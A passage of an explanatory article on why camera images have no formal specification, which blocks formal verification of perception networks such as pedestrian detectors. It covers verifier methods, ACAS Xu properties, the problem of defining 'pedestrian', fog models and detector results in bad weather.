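# Why the images a neural network sees have no formal specification, and how this blocks formal verification

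## What must be stated before a neural network can be verified?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long used it on ordinary software, and since at least 2010 researchers have tried it on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Such a proof needs the network itself and descriptions of the inputs to be covered and the outputs that count as correct. For some networks, both descriptions are easy to write. For a network that reads camera images, describing the inputs is the obstacle, because nobody has an exact description of, say, all images that contain a pedestrian.

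### Networks, images and specifications

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, computed by a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants.

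Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example small enough to check by hand:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ whenever x₁ is larger, so the network computes the maximum of its two inputs. This property can be stated in one line: for all x₁, x₂ and y, if N(x₁, x₂) = y, then y = max(x₁, x₂).

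Bollig then keeps the same connections but changes the weights to less round numbers, such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), which is nearly the maximum. The input (3, 2) alone is enough to disprove the claim that the network computes the maximum. A specification that accepts approximate answers must state how large the error can be and for which inputs, since at (4, 93) the output is 92.79 and the error has grown to 0.21.

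A neural network takes an image as an array of pixel values. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The set of all possible arrays of a given size is called pixel space, and most of its members look like noise.

The general form of the problem is short. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write a specification as a pair: a condition Φ on inputs and a condition Ψ on outputs. The verification problem is whether

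for every x, if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(N(x)) holds.

Φ is the input specification, which defines the inputs the proof must cover. Nothing in the formula ensures that these are the inputs people care about. If Φ leaves out a dangerous case, the proof can succeed even though the danger remains.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier is a program that takes the network and the specification and searches for an input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ. If it finds one, running the network on that input confirms the failure. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds. A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reports either that the property holds or that it does not.

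Verification can take a very long time. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once it is fixed which of the two each ReLU does, the whole network is linear and standard methods can solve the problem quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on all networks is unlikely to exist.

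Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers. The formula encodes each ReLU as two alternatives, and the solver works through them, dropping whole branches when it finds a contradiction.

A mixed-integer program expresses this with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU with input z and output y gets a variable b that is either 0 or 1. The constraints are y ≥ 0, y ≤ M·b, z ≤ M·b and |z − y| ≤ M·(1 − b), where M is a very large constant. Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0, which are the two cases of a ReLU.

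General-purpose tools did badly at verifying neural networks in 2017. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries to four SMT solvers, with a four-hour limit. Two solvers answered two queries each, and the others answered none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser given a mixed-integer version of the queries, answered three almost immediately but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Their own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to violate the ReLU relation, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds on the variables determined which case applied to each of the rest.

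Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It starts from the range of values each input may take and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value each neuron can produce. The result is an over-approximation, a set that is easier to compute with and is guaranteed to contain all the network's possible outputs. If the whole set satisfies Ψ, the true outputs do too, so the method is sound. If part of the set violates Ψ, the result is inconclusive because the network may never produce those outputs, so bound propagation alone is incomplete.

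Branch-and-bound methods fix this by splitting the problem at a ReLU and computing tighter bounds for each half, repeating the process until they prove every piece or find a real counterexample. Ren and colleagues call this the state of the art among methods that refine an approximation.

### A specification that fits in a few inequalities

Researchers in the field often return to the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first built it as a lookup table from sensor measurements to steering advisories. The table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, a worry for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained an array of 45 small networks to replace it in under 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues used an early prototype of these networks as their test case. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. In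 the view of Katz and colleagues, such testing cannot rule out faults in a network, because its inputs vary continuously and errors can occur between the tested points.

The system has seven inputs. Two of them, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which of the 45 networks runs. The other five go into that network: the distance ρ to the intruding aircraft, the angle θ at which it lies, its relative heading ψ, the speed v_own of one's own aircraft, and the intruder's speed v_int. The network outputs five scores, one each for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

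The first property that Katz and colleagues tested concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. In words, the score for "clear of conflict" should then stay below a fixed threshold. In numbers:

| Part of the specification | Condition |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km) |
| Own speed | v_own ≥ 1,145 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | v_int ≤ 60 feet per second |
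| Required output | score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500 |

The property places no extra condition on the angles, so the intruder may be in any direction and have any heading. Three inequalities on the inputs cover infinitely many encounters. Reluplex proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds in total (about four and a half days) and required about 1.5 million case splits.

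Today an engineer would write this in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, and store the network in a format called ONNX. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, used both formats to compare the current tools. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, X0, X1 and so on stand for the inputs and Y0, Y1 and so on for the outputs. Apart from the allowed ranges of the inputs, the property comes down to four lines:

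```
(assert (>= X0 55947.691))
(assert (>= X3 1145.0))
(assert (<= X4 60.0))
(assert (> Y0 1500.0))
```

The last line states the opposite of the property the engineer wants. The query tests whether any input makes all the lines true at once, so "unsatisfiable" means that no input allowed by the other lines violates the property.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, found that version 1.0 of the language had no precise grammar or defined meaning, and that solvers had come to accept incompatible variants. Version 2.0 gives the language both. It also requires each query to declare what kind of numbers the network uses. Many solvers reason as if the network computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the deployed one. Under version 2.0, a solver may assume exact arithmetic only if the query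 declares its numbers as "real". Reluplex has a related weakness. Its method is sound in theory, but its implementation uses rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

Even with inputs this clear, it is easy to specify the wrong property. The first property bounds the score for "clear of conflict" without requiring that it be the lowest, so proving it does not show that the aircraft receives that advisory. The second property keeps the same input conditions and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. This behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the specification was at fault. A counterexample to another property exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup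 table, which the authors expected retraining to fix. They could tell these cases apart partly because they could compare the network with the table.

All these properties also concern a single evaluation of one network. Whether a series of advisories keeps two moving aircraft apart depends on how the networks and flight physics interact in a closed loop, which Katz and colleagues left to later work. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reported that the early prototype's networks can fail to keep the aircraft apart. So it is not surprising that, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a number of people in the field, including its author, consider specification harder than verification.

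### When the inputs are pixels

With ACAS Xu, the difficulty is choosing the right inequalities. An expert who thinks 55,947 feet is the wrong distance can propose another number. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the inputs being few and each having a known meaning. They add that the system does no perception, since the network receives the intruder's existence and position as given.

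Suppose instead that the network is a pedestrian detector for a car and takes as input the 224-by-224 colour picture from earlier. Input number 70,000 is then the brightness of one colour at one spot. A value of 0.4 there could come from a coat, a tree trunk or a wet road. Any limit on that number would exclude some pictures with pedestrians and allow many without, and nobody could say what the limit was for, because whether a picture shows a pedestrian depends on how thousands of values relate to one another.

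An engineer can write a query about such a network, and Roy and colleagues show how to declare an image of exactly this size as an input. But the query's conditions can contain only constants, sums, products and comparisons, joined by "and" and "or". The language has no built-in term for "contains a pedestrian", so the engineer would have to define it using pixel values. The specification language in Bollig's notes is similarly limited to sets of images that a formula of linear arithmetic can define. Such a formula can define "all pictures that differ only slightly from this one", which is the basis of local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same under all small changes to one given image. Bollig calls it incredibly challenging to write down when a picture shows a dog, and adds that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network.

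A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as road type, weather and light, in which its makers intend it to operate. An ODD might include "motorways, by day, in no more than light rain". These are conditions on the world, but Φ has to be a condition on 150,528 brightness values. It would have to mark out the small part of pixel space made up of the operating images, which are the images the camera will deliver in use.

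## Why is there no definition of the images that contain a pedestrian?

Girard-Satabin and colleagues begin with a property most people would want of a self-driving car: for any image containing pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle, the car detects and avoids all of them. They divide this into detecting every pedestrian and avoiding every detected pedestrian. Avoidance depends on positions and speeds, so inequalities like those for ACAS Xu can express it. The formula for detection, which concerns images, remains incomplete.

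### Two blanks in the formula

For a network f, the incomplete formula looks like this:

for every x in ?, ?(f(x))

The first question mark stands for the set of images the proof must cover. This set has to be narrower than all of pixel space. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies an Audi network that computes where a car should drive next. The paper reports that a verifier that starts from all of pixel space always returns counterexamples, such as pictures without any texture, and that experts reject these because no camera would produce anything like them.

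In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) use the term "data manifold" for the set of inputs that a network will meet in operation, which for a camera network are the operating images. They argue that a specification should cover only this set, since there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that never occur. They also say that in most cases the set has no precise mathematical definition.

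The second question mark stands for the condition on the output. The network should report all the pedestrians in x, so the condition depends on whether x contains pedestrians and where they are. The array has no entry that gives this information. For a network that only answers yes or no, the engineer can put the pedestrian condition on the input instead, by letting Φ(x) mean "x is an operating image and contains a pedestrian" and having Ψ require the answer "yes". But "contains a pedestrian" still has no definition in terms of pixel values.

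### The number of images is not the obstacle

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Each value takes 8 bits, so it has 256 possible levels. That gives 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, different images, which is too many for any computer to go through.

Verifiers do not need to check inputs one at a time. In the ACAS Xu example, three inequalities covered infinitely many aircraft encounters. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, suggest that readers who doubt this think of linear programming, which can show that no point in an infinite region satisfies a given set of linear inequalities.

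Large sets of images can have short descriptions too. Take all the 32-by-32 images whose average brightness is at most a tenth of the maximum. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the description is

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₀₇₂ ≤ 307.2

This set is extremely large, but a verifier can accept the inequality as Φ without any change. More pixels usually make a proof slower, but a faster verifier would not solve the separate problem of having no definition to use as Φ.

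### Would a definition already be a perfect detector?

Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that the missing definition is as hard to produce as the thing it is supposed to check. If someone could tell without error from the pixels how many pedestrians an image contains and where they are, the original problem would already be solved. Spelled out for a yes-or-no detector, the argument runs:

1. Suppose D(x) is an exact condition on pixel values that is true when x contains a pedestrian and false otherwise.
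2. A computer can evaluate D on any given image.
3. So a car could run D on each camera image and detect pedestrians without error.
4. The neural network would then be unnecessary.

Bollig's remark about pictures of dogs is a short version of the same argument. The argument proves less than it seems to, because step 4 does not follow if D takes an hour to evaluate. A car needs its answer in a fraction of a second, but a slow D could still serve as a specification for a fast network.

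A specification can be easier to write than the program that meets it. A sorting program must return a list in ascending order that contains exactly the numbers it received. That sentence is a complete specification, but it doesn't describe how to sort. Similarly, the prime factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them together.

Both examples depend on the output containing enough information to check it. A checker can compare a sorted list with the original. The answer "yes, there is a pedestrian" contains only the claim itself, so checking it means solving the problem again. A detector that draws boxes around pedestrians provides more information, but still not enough. Checking a box means deciding whether that part of the image contains a pedestrian, and checking that the detector missed nobody means answering the same question about everything outside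 the boxes.

Sorting is also easier to specify because its specification relates numbers in the input to numbers in the output. Whether a detector is correct depends on something outside both. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) write f for the function by which people label images, and treat the network as an approximation of f learned from a finite number of labelled examples. There is no formula for f. Cheng and colleagues likewise assume that the set of images with some property is unknown, but that an "oracle", such as a person, can say whether any single image belongs to it.

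Such an oracle judges only the images it is shown, one at a time, but a specification has to cover images that nobody has looked at. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reject the training set as a substitute for a specification because it is necessarily incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the possible inputs.

The circularity argument therefore shows only that writing an exact definition is at least as hard as building a perfect detector, possibly a very slow one, and nobody has built a perfect detector. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes it as an advantage that neural networks need no explicit specification, since this makes them suitable for tasks that nobody can specify in detail. Engineers tend to use networks for tasks, like pedestrian detection, where they could not have written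 the rules, so the networks that most need a specification often lack one.

### Attempts to write the definition

Salay and Czarnecki try to specify "pedestrian" with two conditions. Their sufficient condition, which guarantees that an object is a pedestrian, is that it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, and is standing. Their necessary condition, which every pedestrian meets, is that the object is less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall. The network would then have to decide only about objects that meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

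The gap between the two conditions is wide. A person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is hidden all fail the sufficient condition, while a dustbin meets the necessary one. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the conditions hold with high likelihood, which is not enough for a proof. A shop mannequin has all the listed limbs but is not a pedestrian, and a street performer on stilts is a pedestrian but may be taller than the 8-foot limit. A year earlier, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had set that limit at 9 feet.

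Even if the conditions had no exceptions, a verifier could not use them. In logical notation, the sufficient condition is that the image contains things l, l′, t, a, a′ and h such that Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′) and Head(h) hold. Each of these words needs a definition in pixel values, and Salay and Czarnecki consider legs and arms as unspecifiable as pedestrians. They call this the grounding problem. To get around it, they suggest a language closer to the image, such as a wire-frame model of the body that a program can fit to the pixels. The method they cite for this still learns part of its model from examples.

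They also propose requirements that avoid the definition altogether. An invariant is a change to the input that should not affect the answer. One of their examples is a function, moveRight, that shifts the picture one pixel to the right:

for every image I, F(moveRight(I)) = F(I)

As an exact requirement on all images, this rules out every useful detector. Suppose that moveRight fills the empty column on the left with black. After 224 shifts, an image 224 pixels wide is entirely black. No single shift may change the answer, so F must give every image the answer it gives the black one. The requirement therefore needs an exception for when the pedestrian leaves the frame, and to write it, one has to say when an image no longer contains a pedestrian.

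A more promising route is to require more than necessary. Salay and Czarnecki think that "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be completely specified, but that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can, using sensors such as lidar or radar and conventional programming. A car that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians, which may be enough for avoiding collisions. It is not enough if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must know which is a person, or for planning, where Salay and Czarnecki want the car to treat a pedestrian's next movement as less predictable than an ordinary object's. The substitute also does not help with the camera network, because "contains an obstacle" is no easier to write in pixel values than "contains a pedestrian".

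### Unknown, non-existent or undecided?

"There is no definition" can mean that nobody knows a usable description, that none exists, or that there is no agreed fact about which images contain a pedestrian. These claims need different evidence, and only the first has broad support.

There are finitely many 32-by-32 digital images, so if each has a right answer, a list of those containing a pedestrian would be a complete description. The claim that no description exists is therefore literally false, although the list would be far too long to write down. People who make the claim presumably mean that no short description exists, and none of the works discussed here proves that.

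Nearly all sets of images have no short description, because descriptions of n bits can single out at most 2ⁿ different sets, and 10⁷³⁹⁸ images form 2 to the power of 10⁷³⁹⁸ sets. This gives some reason to suspect that the images with pedestrians have no short description, but they are not an arbitrary set. People sort them at a glance with brains of limited size, which suggests that a procedure of manageable size can come close to sorting them correctly.

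A trained pedestrian detector is a long formula that picks out a set of images, and this set overlaps heavily with the set of images that contain a pedestrian. But it is slightly wrong, in ways that nobody can see by reading the weights. Salay and Czarnecki require that a person examining a specification be able to grasp the limits of the set it describes. A formula with millions of learned numbers doesn't meet this requirement, so we cannot use it to judge whether another network is right.

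### People at the edge of the word

For some images, there may be no correct answer to whether they contain a pedestrian. Someone walking across an empty road in daylight is a pedestrian by any standard. It is harder to decide whether an image contains a pedestrian when it shows a person in a wheelchair, a person on an electric scooter, or only one shoe of a person behind a parked van.

People who label training images have to decide such cases, following rules written for the dataset. The rule for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities, is to imagine the human moving one metre. Someone who would walk is a "person", and someone who would use a device is a "rider". A wheelchair user is therefore a rider, in the same class as a motorcyclist, while someone pushing a bicycle is a person. nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, lists wheelchair users as a kind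 of pedestrian but leaves them out of the pedestrian class used to score detectors. A proof that a network finds every pedestrian would therefore mean something different under each dataset's rules.

The detector's purpose can partly settle who it should detect. If the aim is to avoid hurting people, it should detect wheelchair users and scooter riders, whether or not the word "pedestrian" covers them.

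Appealing to purpose does not help with posters. A life-size photograph of a person on a wall and a real person standing there can produce the same array of pixel values x. No condition on x can then be true in one case and false in the other, even though the scenes differ. Salay and Czarnecki raise a similar case, the mannequin in a shop window, and suggest using the surroundings to rule it out. Reflections are a further difficulty because the person is real but stands somewhere else. For images like these, an exact definition in pixel values is impossible in principle. The engineer can still require the network to report posters as well, accepting some needless braking.

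In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for a feature common to everything people call a game and found only overlapping similarities, like those among members of a family. Salay and colleagues make a related point, citing evidence that rules can only partly specify human categories such as "pedestrian" and that examples must specify the rest.

The ancient paradox of the heap concerns a word's borderline cases rather than its clear ones. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing them all does. The moveRight requirement fails in the same way, one pixel column at a time. Some philosophers hold that borderline cases have no right answer. Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), defends the opposite view, that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it lies. Neither view gives an engineer a formula for the images that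 contain a pedestrian.

The main difficulty would probably remain even without borderline cases. The engineer could require "yes" for clear cases, "no" for clear non-cases, and nothing for images in between, but the proof would then need a description of the clear cases, which nobody has. Even an exact definition of an object does not describe how it can appear in pixels. Traffic regulations fix the shape, colour and lettering of stop signs, yet *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network to recognise them instead of describing in logic all the positions, shapes and colours they can have in an image.

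### The crash in Tempe

Designers can also be wrong about pedestrians in cases that would be obvious to any person. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, an investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that the road was dry and lit by street lights. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that Herzberg was walking a bicycle.

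According to Fortune's 2019 report on the NTSB's findings, the vehicle's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system first classified her as a vehicle. It then changed its classification several times and failed to predict that her path would cross the car's. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the finding that the system never accurately classified her as a pedestrian. It also reports that the operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, had been looking down towards her phone.

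Herzberg was outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as Fortune quotes it. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

The failure came from an assumption about where pedestrians are, not from a borderline case. Under the Cityscapes rule, for example, a woman pushing a bicycle is plainly a person. The investigation was about a conventionally engineered system, so it is only an analogy for formal verification, but a close one. Salay and Czarnecki suggest several conditions for a partial specification, including that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road. An engineer could just as easily have added that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. That would have made the set of images smaller and the property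 easier to prove, but the proof would not have covered Herzberg.

### How strongly researchers put it

The claim that perception cannot be fully specified predates Reluplex. Salay and colleagues credit it to Spanfelner and colleagues, who in 2012 examined ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Salay and colleagues write that functions like perception "may be *inherently unspecifiable*". In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) consider it hard to write specifications for learned components, "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", meaning that human judgement is the standard. They conclude that one should specify the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object.

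Huang and colleagues say that image classification tasks lack a formal specification "in the usual sense". Cheng and colleagues call it "practically impossible" to express an input condition such as "the road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on pixels. Serrano and colleagues go further and call it impossible to specify the correct classification of pedestrians in a form that a neural network verifier can analyse. None of them offers a proof. The last two groups both use trained networks in place of the missing definitions, so "impossible" is best read as a judgement about definitions written by hand.

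Recent authors mostly agree. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write that specifying what a network should do with images or text is often impractical, "if not impossible". This support is less independent than it seems, because *CAMUS* and *The CAISAR Platform* share two authors, one of whom also worked with Cordeiro and colleagues. But *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also starts from the lack of specifications for learned modules. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing them an open challenge, and notes that even "the robot is near the obstacle" requires either another classifier or detector, or a feature extractor built by hand for the task.

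Large general-purpose AI models may speed up part of the work of writing specifications. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using them to draft requirements, which consistency checks, empirical evidence and human reviewers would then have to validate. The paper still describes specification as a persistent bottleneck. A model can turn a sentence about pedestrians into a logical formula, but the formula will need a symbol for "pedestrian", which still has no definition in terms of pixels.

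For example, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) formalises "detect pedestrians reliably" as the requirement that the detector's confidence exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second whenever an object is a pedestrian less than 30 metres away. The formula has exact numbers for the distance, confidence and time limit, but it doesn't define a pedestrian. Instead, it takes as given a true-or-false value named is_ped. If that value comes from the detector under test, is_ped is false for every pedestrian the detector fails to recognise, and the requirement is met automatically. If the value comes from another source, that source has to recognise pedestrians without error.

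## How much do weather, light and camera angle change an image?

Even if everyone agreed on who counts as a pedestrian, the same person standing on the same spot could produce very different pixel values, depending on the weather, the light, and the camera's position and settings. Physics explains much of this variation, so one might hope to use it to define the missing set of images.

### From a scene to an array of numbers

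An image depends partly on scene parameters, the numbers that describe a scene, such as distance, pose, fog density and sun angle. It also depends on many things that nobody has listed. In symbols:

x = g(s, e)

Here x is the image, s the listed scene parameters, e everything else that affects the image, and g the whole process that turns a scene into pixel values.

The geometry of this process has an exact model. In an ideal camera, an object of height H at distance d appears f·H/d pixels high, where f is the focal length in pixels. For the 224-by-224 picture used earlier, f = 200 gives a field of view of about 58 degrees. A person 1.75 metres tall is then 35 pixels high at 10 metres and about 9 pixels high at 40 metres.

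Turning this camera by one degree shifts the middle of the picture by about 3.5 pixels. Where the edge of a dark coat (brightness 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) moves across a lighter wall (0.6), the pixels it crosses change by 0.4. Researchers who verify image networks often let each pixel change by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, so this change is about 13 times the largest their proofs cover. For networks that estimate an object's position and orientation, Liu (2023) suggests a more practical requirement in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, which is that the error should stay bounded when the camera moves or the lighting changes.

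There are also good models of reflection, at least for a given material. The brightness of a matte surface depends on how much light reaches it, at what angle, and what fraction it reflects. A wet coat is darker than a dry one, and a retroreflective strip sends headlight beams back towards the car. But physics can only predict how a coat will look once its pattern and material are specified, and there is no limit to the patterns and materials that people might wear.

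The sensor adds noise. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100, so night images look grainy. This noise follows a well-understood probability distribution with no strict maximum, so in principle almost any array of pixel values could occur, although most are far too improbable to matter. An exact set of operating images would therefore need a probability cut-off, and physics doesn't determine where to put it.

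The camera then processes what the sensor recorded. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) describes a typical sequence that includes correcting defective pixels and uneven lens brightness, reconstructing colours, adjusting tones, removing noise and sharpening. Manufacturers often don't publish the details. Many cameras also adapt to the scene, so an oncoming headlight in one corner of the image can make a pedestrian in another corner look darker.

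Dirt on the lens is harder still to model. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dirt and insects on a sensor's protective surface as causes of blind spots. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) imitates dirty, scratched and wet lenses by laying masks and randomly placed patches over existing street images. This produces plausible examples but doesn't describe every splash of mud that could land on a lens. *SOLAS* (2025) reports that driving simulation lacks realistic models of optical defects even for clean lenses.

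### A pedestrian in fog

Fog has a simple and widely used model, which Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025) set out in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*. Water droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from the pedestrian to the camera. They also scatter light from the surroundings into the camera, and this added light is called airlight. The result is:

observed = true × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

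Here t is the fraction of the pedestrian's light that gets through the fog, d is the distance in metres, and β measures the fog's density.

Take β = 0.05 per metre. If visibility means the distance at which contrast falls to 2% of its original value, this is fog with a visibility of about 78 metres. (Ding and colleagues use a threshold of 5%, which gives 60 metres for the same fog.) Let the pedestrian's coat have a true brightness of 0.2 and the airlight a brightness of 0.8. The airlight value is realistic, since *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) derived a range of 0.64 to 0.86 from real images of daytime fog. At 40 metres:

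t = exp(−0.05 × 40) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.135

observed = 0.2 × 0.135 + 0.8 × 0.865 ≈ 0.72

The coat's pixels have changed by 0.52, more than 16 times the bound of 8/255. A wall right behind the pedestrian has a true brightness of 0.6 but now appears as 0.77. The difference in brightness between the coat and the wall has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.05.

The same calculation for other densities, with the pedestrian still at 40 metres, gives:

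| β (per metre) | Visibility (2% threshold) | Observed brightness of coat | Change, as a multiple of 8/255 | Difference between coat and wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no fog | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.004 | 980 m | 0.29 | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 390 m | 0.40 | 6.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 78 m | 0.72 | 16.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 39 m | 0.79 | 18.8 | 0.007 |

Meteorologists define fog as visibility below one kilometre, so even the thinnest fog exceeds the bound. In the densest fog in the table, the coat and the wall differ by about two of the 256 brightness levels, a difference that sensor noise can easily hide.

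These changes are large but can be described briefly. Given one clear picture and the distance to the object at each pixel, the formula generates every foggy version of that picture by varying only β and the airlight. This set of images is well defined, but it covers only one known scene, and the formula doesn't specify which clear pictures to start from.

Ding and colleagues point out that the formula describes the light reaching the camera, but nearly all earlier work applies it directly to stored pixel values. Cameras usually apply gamma correction before storing an image, which brightens dark areas more than light ones. With a typical exponent of 1/2.2, the same fog raises the coat's stored value from 0.48 to 0.86, a change of 0.38 instead of the 0.52 it would be without gamma correction.

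The usual version of the model assumes that fog is equally dense everywhere. Ding and colleagues assume only that it is equally dense within a local area, and they restrict their work to daytime. They say the model does not hold for rain or snow, whose particles vary too much in space and time.

β is also hard to estimate from a picture. According to Ding and colleagues, estimating it generally requires views of the same object at several known distances. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) does not estimate fog density from its images, even though the fog filled a chamber of known length, because nobody had separately calibrated the camera's response, the exposure or the brightness of the fog. An engineer who limited a proof to "β at most 0.05" would often be unable to tell whether the proof covered a given road image.

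### What bad weather does to detectors

A large change in pixel values may not change a detector's output, so the effect on detection has to be measured. Older benchmarks such as ImageNet-C (2019) added artificial noise, blur and fog to clean photographs. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) instead used images taken in real bad weather. They trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a mostly Swiss collection.

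Their score, average precision, penalises both missed objects and false alarms, and counts a detection as correct only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true one. Compared with clear weather, the scores for people fell by these amounts across the five detectors:

| Condition | Fall in score for people |
|---|---|
| Fog | 9–13% |
| Rain | 21–27% |
| Snow | 1–11% |
| Night | 35–49% |

The detector with the best clear-weather score for people found 55% of them in clear daylight and 36% at night. Mahin and colleagues attribute such drops solely to the change in conditions, but the city, camera and labelling changed too, so their study cannot show this. Another reason for caution is that all five detectors scored better on buses in fog than in clear weather, though fog presumably doesn't make buses easier to see. The foggy images contained only 23 buses, which may have been easy to detect.

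The modest fall in fog is compatible with the worked example, in which the pedestrian almost vanished, because the label "fog" covers every density in the table above. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) notes that real datasets typically do not record visibility, but tests with artificial fog can control it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) ran such a test on drone detection and found that most of the loss came within a narrow range of light to moderate fog. The detector missed many more drones, but it located the ones it found about as accurately as before. Testing only clear air and heavy fog would not have shown where the steep fall began.

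Water on the lens can matter more than rain in the air. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes an outdoor camera test on a rainy December day. The pedestrian detection rate was 100% with a clear lens and no rain, 8.3% in rain, and 41.6% in rain when a jet of air cleaned the lens. The exact percentages mean little because the test was small and the rates were averaged over 10-second intervals. But the jet cleared the lens without changing the rainfall, so the improvement suggests that much of the loss came from drops on the lens.

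### Clothes that people see and some cars miss

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, tested whether more visible pedestrians are also easier for cars to detect. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin moving along a crosswalk in the dark. All three cars used cameras to trigger automatic braking, and two also had radar.

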